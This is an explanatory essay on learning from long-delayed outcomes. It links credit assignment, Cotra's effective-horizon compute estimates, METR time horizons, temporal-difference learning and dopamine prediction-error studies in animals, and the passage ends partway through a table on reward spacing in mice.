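# How people learn skills whose results take years, and what it implies for training AI

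## Why outcomes that take years are hard to learn from

People learn most skills from results that come quickly. A tennis player sees where the ball lands, and a cook can taste the soup. Founders, research scientists, strategists and senior managers wait years for the results of their largest decisions, and they make only a handful of these decisions in a career. How people become good at this kind of work is a question for neuroscience, the psychology of expertise and management research. It also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because the cost of training a machine to do the same work depends on how much experience it needs before it can tell good decisions from bad.

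Suppose a founder starts a company at thirty to sell scheduling software to hospitals. In the first year she chooses which hospitals to approach, whom to hire and how much money to raise. When she is thirty-eight, a larger firm buys the company or it closes. Either way, she has one result. If she starts another company at once, and each one takes eight years, she will have five results by seventy.

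Investors nonetheless pay more to back experienced founders, and universities let senior professors steer a doctoral student's choice of topic, though the student may need five years to find out whether the topic was good. This trust may be misplaced. If it is justified, founders and professors must have learned from something besides final results, because five results teach very little.

### Kinds of feedback

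*Outcome feedback* is information from the final result, such as the sale or closure of the company. *Intermediate feedback* is information about how well things are going that arrives before the final result, such as a hospital renewing its contract or an adviser frowning at the hiring plan. *Self-generated feedback* is intermediate feedback that comes from judging one's own work or prospects, as when the founder rereads her sales pitch and finds it weak. A *proxy milestone* is an early, observable event that stands in for a distant outcome, such as a first customer or a student's first published paper.

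The founder's sense of how the company is likely to fare is a rough example of a *value function*, a learned estimate of how well things will turn out from the present situation. Evolution, culture and earlier training have also given her a *prior*, which is whatever a learner brings to a task.

All the quicker signals help only to the extent that they track the outcome. For example, a founder can please every adviser and still go bankrupt.

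Outcome feedback has its own problem, *credit assignment*, which means working out which earlier decisions caused a later result. Suppose the founder makes 400 significant decisions in eight years. They all contribute to a single outcome. If one company in five succeeds, learning only whether hers did gives her about 0.7 bits of information on average, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Five companies would give her less than four bits about 2,000 decisions. In practice she learns more from a failure, since she may remember that the hospital's purchasing office took fourteen months to sign anything. But she could see that delay long before the company closed, so that lesson came from intermediate feedback.

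The *nominal horizon* is the time from a decision until its real outcome is known, here eight years. The *effective horizon* is how much experience a learner must process, on average, to tell whether a small change to itself made it better or worse. The effective horizon can be shorter than the nominal one. A chess game may last four hours, but a player who blunders away the queen usually finds out on the next move. The effective horizon can also be much longer. A poker player sees the result of a hand within minutes but may need thousands of hands to learn whether a new way of betting is an improvement.

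### How many results a lesson takes

With outcome feedback alone, the founder is in the poker player's position, except that each hand lasts eight years. Say that she wants to compare two strategies, selling to large hospitals and selling to small clinics, and that in truth the first succeeds 30% of the time and the second 20%. Statisticians have a standard approximation for the number of trials, n, that such a comparison requires of each strategy:

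n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means that if the strategies were equally good, the test would show a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 0.3 and 0.2, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 companies for each strategy and 580 in total. Running them one after another, at eight years each, would take 4,640 years.

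Even a large difference takes too long to detect. The founder would need about 17 trials of each strategy, or some 270 years, to tell one that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 10% of the time. Small differences take far longer, because the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. To tell a 21% success rate from a 20% one, the founder would need more than 25,000 companies of each kind. Small differences matter a good deal, since much of skill consists of many slight improvements.

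Five companies are unlikely to give a founder much evidence about her strategy, even if she only needs to lean the right way rather than meet a statistician's standard of proof. Suppose she starts with even odds on whether her strategy succeeds 30% or 20% of the time, and updates after each company. A success multiplies the odds in favour of the better strategy by 1.5 (0.3 divided by 0.2), and a failure multiplies them by 0.875 (0.7 divided by 0.8). Three successes in five companies would bring her to 72% confidence that she has the better strategy, but even if she does have it, her chance of doing that well is only about 16%. Her most likely record is one success in five, which would lower her confidence to 47%.

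Pooling results across founders gets around the shortage of outcomes, since an industry as a whole does produce 580 companies. But the founders, markets and years differ, and credit assignment is no easier. Individual founders then receive the industry's lessons as advice or common knowledge, shaped by other people's judgement.

### What a long horizon would cost a machine

In machine learning, the same difficulty increases the computation needed for training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, a system that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. The estimate depends heavily on what Cotra called the effective horizon length, the source of the term "effective horizon" used above. It is the amount of data a model has to process, on average, before one can tell with a chosen degree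 of confidence whether a small change to the model, or "perturbation", helped or did harm. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes the definition in full.

A subjective second is roughly as much experience as a person takes in during one second. For a language model, that is three or four words of text. By this measure, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about 3,000 years of reading.

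Cotra lists several reasons why one task may have a far longer effective horizon than another, and all of them apply to founding a company. True signals of success may be sparse, and the proxy signals used in their place may be noisy or biased, as when customers praise a product they will never buy. A single action may take a long time to play out, and chance may decide much of the result. Some situations may also be very rare but very important, such as a once-in-ten-years lawsuit that could bankrupt the firm. Predicting the next word of a text is at the other extreme, because the correct answer follows every guess immediately. Cotra expected reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, to generally have longer effective horizons than training of this kind.

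The effective horizon enters the cost through a short formula:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of arithmetical operations the model performs per subjective second. Cotra's central value for a transformative model was about 10¹⁶.
- H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds.
- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets. The central value was about 3 × 10¹⁴.
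- K and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model. K × P^α gives the number of effective horizons the model must go through, which one can think of as the number of separate lessons.

H is the length of each training example, K × P^α is the number of examples, and F is the compute used per second of training. Total training compute is the product of the three, so making each example a thousand times longer means training takes a thousand times as much compute.

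One of Cotra's examples is training a fairly small model to pick up unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does, with an assumed effective horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. The model has 3 × 10⁹ parameters and performs 10¹¹ operations per subjective second. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, it needs about 65 billion lessons. Multiplying the number of lessons by the horizon in seconds and the operations per second gives around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which Cotra priced at $200 million. If only the effective horizon changed, the same training would cost roughly $60,000 with a horizon of one second and nearly $2 trillion with a horizon of one year.

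For the transformative model, Cotra considered every value of H from one second to several years plausible and called it the biggest source of uncertainty in the estimate. The forecast therefore split the range into three bands, each covering a factor of a thousand:

| Band | Effective horizon | Median horizon | Median training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | about 10³¹ |
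| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | about 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | about 10³⁸ |

(The original gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long band, evidently by mistake.) The medians rise by a factor of about three thousand from band to band, somewhat more than the factor of a thousand expected from H alone, but they are round figures from very wide probability distributions. Cotra based the top of the long band, 32 years, on human evolution. That is longer than our ancestors needed to grow up and reproduce, and natural selection may have needed whole generations to separate better learners from worse ones.

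The median training requirement is ten million times as high in the long band as in the short one. Two forecasters who agree on everything else in the formula can still differ by that much if one believes that a machine must wait for real outcomes to learn long-range judgement and the other believes that quick signals are enough.

These numbers are an outdated forecast from Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), and they describe training with that year's methods. The accompanying note warned that the estimates were "very much in flux", and within two years Cotra had moved the expected arrival of transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. A later retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, cites an analysis which found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the methods that use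 it. Better methods and cheaper chips make training less expensive in every band, but H remains in the formula, and so does the question of which band applies.

### A different "time horizon"

A similar phrase, "time horizon", appears in current AI news with another meaning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a time horizon for each leading model, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long human experts take to complete each task in a large set, mostly software tasks, largely by paying skilled people to attempt them. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the system a 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult a task the system can complete, expressed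 as human working time. The system usually finishes much sooner than a human would.

This figure has grown fast. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The two senses are easy to confuse, especially because Cotra now works at METR and uses the newer one in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

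A time horizon of a week is little evidence of whether a system can learn from distant results. An expert may need a week to write a program that an automatic test can check in a minute, so a long task can have quick feedback. A founder may choose her market in an afternoon and wait eight years to learn whether she chose well. Most of METR's tasks are like the programming one, with success criteria that a computer can check. METR (2026), a note by one of the measure's designers, acknowledges that nobody can say whether a system with a three-year time horizon could manage a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager, because none of the test tasks involved back-and-forth with a person.

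The delay before feedback still seems to affect what AI learns well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It adds that the method is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. In 2020, Cotra suggested that human feedback and other quick signals might shorten the effective horizon of such work. People choose research directions and found companies with at most a few outcomes each to learn from, which raises the question of whether the effective horizon can be far shorter than the nominal one.

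## Learning from changes in expectation, and the evidence from dopamine

When a hospital signs a contract for the founder's scheduling software, her chance of eventually selling her company rises. If she can treat that rise as a result, she can learn some lessons without waiting eight years. *Temporal-difference learning* is a procedure based on this idea. It uses each new estimate of how well things will turn out to correct the one before it, without waiting for the final result. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, introduced it in the early 1980s. According to *A Rewarding Line of Work*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Sutton had been disappointed as a student to find that machine learning research was mostly about learning from examples, whereas animals do things to get rewards.

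In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how an AI system could learn to run a start-up, where the reward may come once in ten years. Sutton replied that temporal-difference learning already handles the same problem on a smaller scale. A chess player wants to win but has to learn from shorter-term events, such as taking an opponent's piece. Taking the piece raises the player's prediction of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that led to it. Similarly, a founder who makes progress comes to believe the ten-year goal is more likely, and "that rewards the steps along the way."

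This answer works only if the player or the founder already has a sensible prediction to revise. The method's equations show more clearly how much depends on the quality of that prediction.

### The update rule

The value of a situation is the total reward a learner can expect from that moment on:

V(t) = E[r(t) + γ r(t + 1) + γ² r(t + 2) + …]

- V(t) is the value at time t.
- r(t) is the reward that arrives at time t.
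- E[ ] means the average over all the ways things might go.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The lower it is, the less a delayed reward counts. At γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it comes.

The obvious way to learn these values is to make an estimate, wait until everything has played out, add up the rewards and compare. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait with a little algebra. Everything after r(t) in the sum is just γ times the value at the next moment, so

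V(t) = E[r(t) + γ V(t + 1)]

True values always satisfy this equation. The learner's estimates, written V̂, may not, and the gap between the two sides is an error that the learner can calculate one step later:

δ(t) = r(t) + γ V̂(t + 1) − V̂(t)

Here δ (delta) is the temporal-difference error. It is a form of *reward prediction error*, the difference between what the learner expected and what happened, except that "what happened" includes a new expectation. The learner then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

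new V̂(t) = old V̂(t) + α δ(t)

The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap each update closes. It is usually small because the result of any single step is partly luck.

For the founder, let the reward be 1 if the company ends in a successful sale and 0 otherwise, and let γ be 1. The value of a situation is then the probability of success. Suppose she estimates this probability at 0.05 when she has a working prototype and at 0.15 when she has her first paying customers. No reward has arrived when the customers sign, so the error is 0 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. With a learning rate of 0.1, her estimate for the prototype stage rises to 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.06, years before any sale of the company.

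The estimate can also fall. If a year passes and no hospital will pay, she might put her chances at 0.01, and the same rule lowers the prototype's estimated value from 0.05 to 0.046. If half of all prototypes find customers, repeated updates bring the estimate to around 0.08, the average of 0.15 and 0.01.

These updates improve her forecasts. She also uses the same error to improve her decisions by adjusting her *policy*, her rule for choosing what to do. If she won her first customers by letting nurses try the software before anyone spoke to the purchasing office, the error of 0.10 makes her more inclined to do that again. Sutton described this to Patel as the learner watching its value function go up and down and adjusting its policy accordingly.

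### How much waiting it saves

Judging a strategy by an early result can take far less data than waiting for the final outcome. Suppose that letting nurses try the software first wins paying customers 60% of the time, and pitching to the purchasing office does so 40% of the time. Suppose also that 15% of companies with paying customers are eventually sold successfully, compared with 1% of those without. Starting with the nurses then leads to a successful sale in 9.4% of cases, and starting with the purchasing office in 6.6%. By the formula for comparing two strategies, the founder would need about 1,470 companies per strategy to tell those two rates apart, but only 94 to tell 60% from 40%. If customers sign within a year and selling the company takes eight, comparing the strategies by whether they win customers takes less than a hundredth of the company-years.

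Ninety-four companies is still more than anyone will start. But the rule works on steps of any size, and a founder may make several hundred sales calls a year. If she has a good idea of what a second meeting is worth, each call gives her a small error to learn from.

The calculation assumes that a company with paying customers has the same prospects however it got them. This is a Markov assumption, meaning that the future depends only on the present situation. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) list it as one of the two main assumptions of temporal-difference learning in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, the paper that tied the method to the brain. In business it often fails. If the nurses' hospitals signed only because the founder gave them a 90% discount, 0.15 is too high, and she will learn faster to do the wrong thing. She can fix this by treating discounted and full-price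 customers as different situations, provided she knows that the difference matters.

### What the method cannot supply

The two numbers that made the saving possible, 15% and 1%, have to come from observing what became of companies with and without paying customers. Temporal-difference learning passes information backwards from outcomes to earlier situations, but it does not create any.

Estimates can be consistent with each other and still be wrong if nobody has checked them against outcomes. Suppose a second founder is overconfident by 0.3 at every stage, so she puts a prototype at 0.35 and paying customers at 0.45. The difference is still 0.10, so when her customers sign, she makes the same correction as the founder with accurate estimates. The same is true at every other stage before the end. Her mistake shows up only when the company is sold or closes and the actual outcome, 1 or 0,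 replaces her estimate. If she always moves on to something new before then, she can stay overconfident for her whole career.

Even a learner who sees the outcomes may need several of them before her estimates for the earliest stages change. A founder might start with estimates of zero for the prototype, the first customers and rapid growth. The first time she sells a company, only the estimate for the growth stage rises, from 0 to 0.1. The second sale raises the estimate for first customers to 0.01, and the third raises the estimate for the prototype to 0.001. More elaborate versions of the method speed this up, but they also have to start from the sale.

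Programs using temporal-difference learning have reached master level at backgammon and chess. They can play one game after another, and every game ends in a real win or loss that corrects the last estimate in the chain. A founder doesn't have a steady supply of final outcomes to learn from. She can learn how paying customers relate to a company's eventual success from people who have seen many companies through to the end, such as an investor with records of several hundred, and then use her own experience to learn what leads to paying customers. In the interview with Patel, Sutton argued more generally that nothing counts as prior knowledge unless there is some "ground truth" to check it against in the normal course of life.

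### Dopamine and the prediction error

Neuroscientists have found a signal in the brain that closely resembles the error signal in temporal-difference learning. It appears in the activity of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Most of these neurons are in two small regions of the midbrain and send fibres to areas involved in motivation and choice, including the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. Drugs such as cocaine prolong dopamine's effects, and rats will press a bar to excite dopamine neurons through an electrode, often choosing this over food. For a long time, such evidence made it natural to think of dopamine as the brain's response to reward itself.

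Recordings from single neurons in monkeys showed a different pattern. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and received a drop of fruit juice. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than normal at the moment the juice would normally have come, more than a second after the light.

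Schultz and colleagues pointed out that δ behaves the same way. Unexpected juice makes r(t) larger than predicted, so the error is positive. Once the light predicts the juice, V̂ jumps when the light appears, and the juice adds no further error. If the juice doesn't come, V̂ falls with no reward to make up for it, so the error is negative. They also trained a simulated learner on a cue followed by a reward twenty time steps later, and its error signal changed in the same way as the neurons' responses. Each kind of response appeared in only 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded.

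Recordings can show that dopamine looks like a teaching signal, but not that it causes learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues tested whether it does in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013). They used optogenetics, in which researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and control them through an optical fibre. Their experiment relied on an effect called blocking. A rat first learns that a sound means sugar water. Then a lamp flashes along with the sound, and the same sugar water follows. The rat normally learns little about the lamp, because the sound already predicts the sugar water and there is no prediction error to learn from.

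The team supplied the missing error in one group of rats by making dopamine neurons fire for a second each time the sugar arrived during the four days when the sound and lamp were presented together. The next day, they turned on the lamp alone. On the first test, these rats spent more time at the sugar port than rats whose neurons did not respond to the stimulating light, and more than rats that had received the same stimulation between trials. The effect was modest, and the difference between groups averaged over all three tests just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

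A second experiment gave a stronger result. When the researchers stopped delivering sugar but stimulated the neurons when it was due, rats kept visiting the port far more than the other rats did, and the difference remained a day later without stimulation. The stimulation did not seem to work by making the sugar more attractive, because rats given a choice of two flavours showed no preference for the one that had been paired with stimulation.

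The rats in the blocking experiment received real sugar at the moment of stimulation, but the founder needs to learn from a contract, which is only a sign of reward to come. Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, tested this kind of learning with second-order conditioning, where an animal learns about a new cue because it leads to a familiar one that already predicts food. When they suppressed dopamine at the start of the familiar cue, the animals failed to learn about the new one. The same suppression had no effect on blocking. If the burst at the familiar cue were simply the prediction of food, suppressing it should have made the food surprising again and so weakened blocking. The burst at a cue therefore seems to drive some learning itself, before any reward arrives.

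*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025), a study of 74 mice, provides the most direct evidence for the calculation itself. It examines a group of neurons in the striatum, called D1 neurons, whose activity behaves like a value estimate. In the first stage, mice smelled an odour and then, three times out of four, received a burst of artificially triggered dopamine release in place of a reward. Over days of training, their D1 neurons came to respond to the odour, and their dopamine neurons developed the familiar pattern of a rise at the odour and a dip when the expected burst did not come. The rise and the dip were both small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water.

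The researchers then stimulated the D1 neurons directly in untrained mice, using seven patterns that included steady trains of pulses and upward and downward ramps. The dopamine neurons responded to changes in the stimulation. Dopamine rose when stimulation began and fell when it stopped, whereas it would have followed the patterns themselves if the neurons simply passed on the value signal. During long steady stimulation, dopamine settled slightly below its normal level. The update rule also implies this, because γV̂ − V̂ is negative when the estimate stays at V̂ and γ is less than 1. Campbell and colleagues used the size of this effect to estimate γ at about 0.53 per second, which means a reward loses nearly half its value with each second of delay, though another group's estimate is closer to 0.9. The next section discusses how a circuit with either discount rate could help anyone learn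 when results take years.

In mice trained with real water, silencing this part of the striatum made dopamine responses to predicted water grow sharply, as if the water had become a surprise, while responses to unpredicted water stayed the same. This is what one would expect if silencing removed the value estimate. The authors caution that natural behaviour also involves other circuits, and that they do not know how much of ordinary learning this one explains.

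There is less evidence from people, because researchers can rarely place sensors in a living human brain. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) cites a 2006 study by Pessiglione and colleagues that linked people's reward-seeking to prediction errors that depend on dopamine. It also cites Kishida and colleagues (2016), who measured dopamine in the human striatum at intervals of less than a second. The signal they found combined the error about the reward a person received with an error about the reward a different choice would have brought. The simple update rule uses only the first of these errors. The second would be useful to a founder, who can often see how a competitor did in a market she turned down.

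### The dispute over what dopamine signals

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) dispute this interpretation in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They propose that the brain learns mainly by looking back. On their account, dopamine marks an event as a "meaningful causal target", something whose causes are worth learning. Some events, such as the taste of sugar, have this status from birth, and others acquire it. When such an event occurs, the animal searches its memory for whatever came before it more often than chance would explain.

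Bayes' rule can convert how often a factor was present in past successes, which a learner finds by looking back, into how likely success is when that factor is present, which is a forward-looking estimate. Suppose 80% of the software companies that reached a successful sale had a former hospital manager on the team, compared with 40% of all software companies, and that 20% of all software companies reach a sale. Then the chance of a sale for a company with a former hospital manager is 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.4, or 40%. A learner who looks back gets the 80% figure by examining successes, without needing to keep a running forecast for every company with a hospital manager on its team.

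In most experiments the two theories predict the same dopamine signals, so Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests where the predictions differ. All measured dopamine release in mice, in the part of the striatum where support for prediction errors had been strongest. In one of the simplest, untrained mice received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. The dopamine response to the drops grew in every animal. If dopamine signaled prediction errors, the response should have shrunk, because each drop should become a little less surprising as the mice get used to receiving sugar in that place.

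Three of the tests are directly relevant to the founder because they examine whether learning moves back one step at a time. Under the standard version of temporal-difference learning, the dopamine response should start near the reward and move back towards the cue as training goes on. The team saw no such movement, although they acknowledge that another recent study had reported it. When one cue led to a second and the second to sugar, the responses to both cues grew together, whereas the response to the later cue should have grown first. Finally, the researchers suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the sugar arrived. This prevented learning in their simulations of temporal-difference learning, but every mouse learned the task.

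Some evidence that seemed to favour prediction errors also fits both theories. Maes and colleagues observed that suppressing dopamine stopped animals from learning what leads to a familiar cue, which is what should happen if dopamine marks that cue as worth explaining.

Defenders of temporal-difference learning reply that the tests ruled out only crude versions of it. To apply the method to an animal, a modeller has to decide which situations the animal treats as distinct, including during the gaps between trials. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) show how much this decision matters in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught 30 mice that an odour meant a 75% chance of water. Some of the mice then received extra water without warning, while others received the same amount preceded by a new odour.

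The mice given unannounced extra water licked less in response to the original odour, and their dopamine response to it dropped. Those given announced extra water licked as much as before, and their dopamine response fell by less. A learner who only looks back from each drop should treat the two cases alike, because half of all the water now followed the original odour in both groups. The model of Jeong and colleagues could not reproduce the difference, but temporal-difference models could if they included a suitable description of the time between trials. Unannounced water raises what a mouse expects while nothing is happening, so the odour raises its expectation by less.

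*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) objects that mice may treat two odours that both lead to water as partly equivalent. If so, announced extra water would still support the general lesson that odours precede water, which would protect the original association even in an animal that learns by looking back. The objection is reasonable, but it gives the looking-back theory the same kind of freedom that its supporters criticise in temporal-difference learning. Jeong and colleagues had conceded that they could not rule out every version of temporal-difference learning, because modellers have unlimited freedom to choose what counts as a situation.

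Other findings suggest that the choice between these two theories is too narrow. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, stimulated dopamine neurons while rats were learning that one event followed another. The rats learned the connection, but the first event did not become valuable to them. This is hard to explain if the dopamine signal only revises estimates of value. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, offer another approach, in which animals learn from a cue in proportion to how much it reduces their uncertainty about when the reward will come.

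Dudhabhate and Costa review thirty years of this work. They call the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They find it clearest in the pathway from the midbrain to the lower part of the striatum, while many other dopamine neurons behave differently. Even in that pathway, the signals mostly match the theory in tasks simple enough for basic temporal-difference learning to solve, and depart from it when animals do something more complicated. Small changes to the theory can account for some of these departures, but others, such as dopamine's role in learning without reward, seem to them impossible to reconcile with an error about value alone. They expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference framework significantly or to abandon it.

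They describe several replacements for the original theory. In one, dopamine still signals prediction errors, but about more than reward, which an animal can use to build a model of what leads to what. Costa has argued for this view in separate research, so their assessment of it is not neutral. But the view would explain both the original theory's success and the results that do not fit it.

### What the argument about horizons loses if the rival is right

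The mathematics would still hold. Temporal-difference learning works in machines whether or not brains use it, and the founder's calculation from 0.05 to 0.06 is arithmetically correct. But Sutton's picture of human learning, in which the brain corrects each expectation using the next one on the way to a distant goal, would lose its biological support. Nobody could cite dopamine as proof that people already solve the ten-year problem this way.

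The more general claim, that a learner can benefit from events long before the final outcome, would still hold. In the theory of Jeong and colleagues, a cue that reliably leads to reward becomes meaningful itself, and the animal starts to learn what causes the cue. A founder who has come to care about paying customers could likewise ask what led to each new contract, years before any sale of the company. She would be learning from the same early event as Sutton's founder, but in a different way.

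If dopamine carries prediction errors about many kinds of events, as well as reward, people may learn even more from each day's experience. The founder learned something about hospitals from waiting fourteen months for one to sign, whether or not her company succeeded. Sutton made a similar point when Patel asked whether a reward is enough to learn from. He thinks a learner builds its model of the world from everything it senses, and that the reward is a small but crucial part of that model.

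If the rival theory is right, learners would still need to see outcomes, and the requirement might be stricter. In that theory, a learner works backwards from a reward, and the remembered link between a cue and a reward changes only when a reward arrives. A founder who has never seen a successful sale of a company therefore could not discover from her own experience that paying customers lead to one. The spacing of rewards may matter too. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, which is relevant to how much a person could learn from something that happens only a few times in a career.

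## How people bridge delays longer than seconds

In most of the dopamine experiments, the reward came within seconds of the cue. The founder's eight years are about 250 million seconds. Researchers have found several ways that brains connect an action with a later result, but each covers only part of the range from seconds to years, and the evidence is weaker for longer delays.

### Traces that last a second or two

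The neurons that produced a choice have usually gone quiet by the time the reward arrives. One solution is an *eligibility trace*, a temporary chemical mark at a synapse, the junction between two neurons. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, set out the theory. When the neurons on both sides of a synapse are active together, they leave a mark that changes nothing by itself. The synapse changes strength only if a third signal, such as a burst of dopamine, arrives before the mark fades:

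rate of change in strength = trace × dopamine signal

Yagishita and colleagues measured how long the mark on a synapse lasts in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* (2014). They used light to separately trigger the release of dopamine and glutamate, which carries ordinary signals between neurons, onto neurons in the striatum. The small bumps where the synapses sit grew only if dopamine arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate.

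This is direct evidence. Gerstner and colleagues review similar traces in other parts of the brain, but those also last only seconds. If a trace halved every second, about a millionth of it would be left after 20 seconds.

Continued brain activity could lengthen the delay over which a reward can still change synapses. *Distinct dopaminergic spike-timing-dependent plasticity rules are suited to different functional roles* (Sosis and Rubin, 2025) describes a computer model of choice in which the synapses barely change if the reward comes long after the trace has faded. Sosis and Rubin therefore assume that the cortex keeps the chosen action partly active until the reward arrives. That might work for a maze, but not for a choice of market that takes eight years to play out, because nobody keeps a choice active in the brain for that long.

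### Neurons with different discount rates

Dopamine neurons also respond less to a cue the longer the reward takes to arrive. Campbell and colleagues estimated a discount factor of 0.53 per second, at which a reward ten seconds away counts for less than 0.2% of its full value. At a factor of 0.9 per second, the same is true of a reward a minute away.

A single discount factor is too simple a model, however. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained mice to associate four odours with water delivered after different delays, from 0.6 to 9.4 seconds. Some dopamine neurons responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while others responded almost as much to the later ones. The discount factors of 50 neurons averaged 0.56 per second but varied widely. The team also tested some of the same neurons in a second task, a virtual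 corridor with water at the end. Neurons that discounted later rewards less in one task tended to do so in the other.

This variety is useful because a value calculated with a single discount factor doesn't separate the size of a reward from its timing. Suppose a neuron discounts at 0.9 per second and a cue gives it a value of 0.656. The cue could mean a reward of 1 in four seconds or a reward of 0.81 in two. A second neuron, discounting at 0.5 per second, would have a value of 0.063 in the first case and 0.203 in the second, so its value shows which reward is coming. Masset and colleagues could work out from the neurons' combined responses roughly when the water was due. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that in rats the time horizon also differs between regions of the striatum.

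Both studies are good evidence that the dopamine system works on several timescales, but all of them are short. To keep half of a reward's value over eight years, a neuron would have to lose less than three billionths of it per second, and nobody has found a neuron that does this.

The circuit could still help the founder with nearer events such as a signed contract, because reading one changes her expectations within a second or so, which is fast enough for dopamine. It is much less certain whether dopamine responds to expectations a person reaches by reasoning, as it does to a tone that predicts juice. Kishida and colleagues found that the dopamine signal they recorded in people also reflected what a different choice would have earned, which hints that it might, but their task had immediate results.

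### Illness hours after a meal

Animals can learn about food over much longer delays. A single bout of sickness can put a mouse or a person off a new food eaten several hours earlier. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, examined how the mouse brain connects the two events. They gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid and, half an hour later, injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. Two days later, the mice for which the flavour had been new avoided it, while mice that had already drunk it safely on four days still preferred it to water.

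The team followed individual neurons in the central amygdala, a region involved in learning about threats. About a third of them responded to the new flavour, but they quietened when the mouse stopped drinking, so the brain did not bridge the delay by keeping them active. When the illness signal came, the flavour neurons started firing again, while neurons that had responded to water hardly did. The neurons that the illness signal reactivated most strongly also responded more to the flavour when the mouse tasted it again days later.

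Reactivation means the brain represents the flavour and the illness at the same time, so mechanisms that work over seconds can link them. There is strong evidence that reactivation happens, but the evidence that it causes the learning is less direct. Destroying the cells that carry the illness signal from the hindbrain abolished the selective reactivation and impaired learning, but those cells may also contribute to learning in other ways.

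Something must also keep the flavour neurons ready to respond for half an hour or more. Zimmerman's team found that new flavours trigger a burst of enzyme activity lasting tens of seconds, and they suspect its later effects last much longer. *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning* (Fleming, Pauli and colleagues, 2026) suggests that another chemical messenger, acetylcholine, may help. Hindbrain neurons release it into the amygdala while a mouse drinks something new and again during the illness that follows. It makes amygdala neurons more responsive.

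Mice can manage this delay partly because they evolved a prior about what causes illness. Of everything a mouse did in the past few hours, its brain links the illness to food, especially unfamiliar food. A founder has no such prior to help her choose among 400 decisions. If she looked for something recent and unfamiliar when her company closed, she might blame the finance director she hired in the last few months, when the real mistake was choosing her market seven years earlier.

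### Learning more from rare rewards

The founder's results are few as well as late. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Dennis Burke and colleagues studied how mice learn from rare rewards. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and got a drop of sugar water about a second later. In the main experiment, the researchers varied only the gap between trials. They counted a mouse as having learned when it began to lick at the tone, before the sugar water came.

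| Average gap between trials | Trials per day | Rewards needed to learn | Gap × rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 50 | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 11 | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 2 | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

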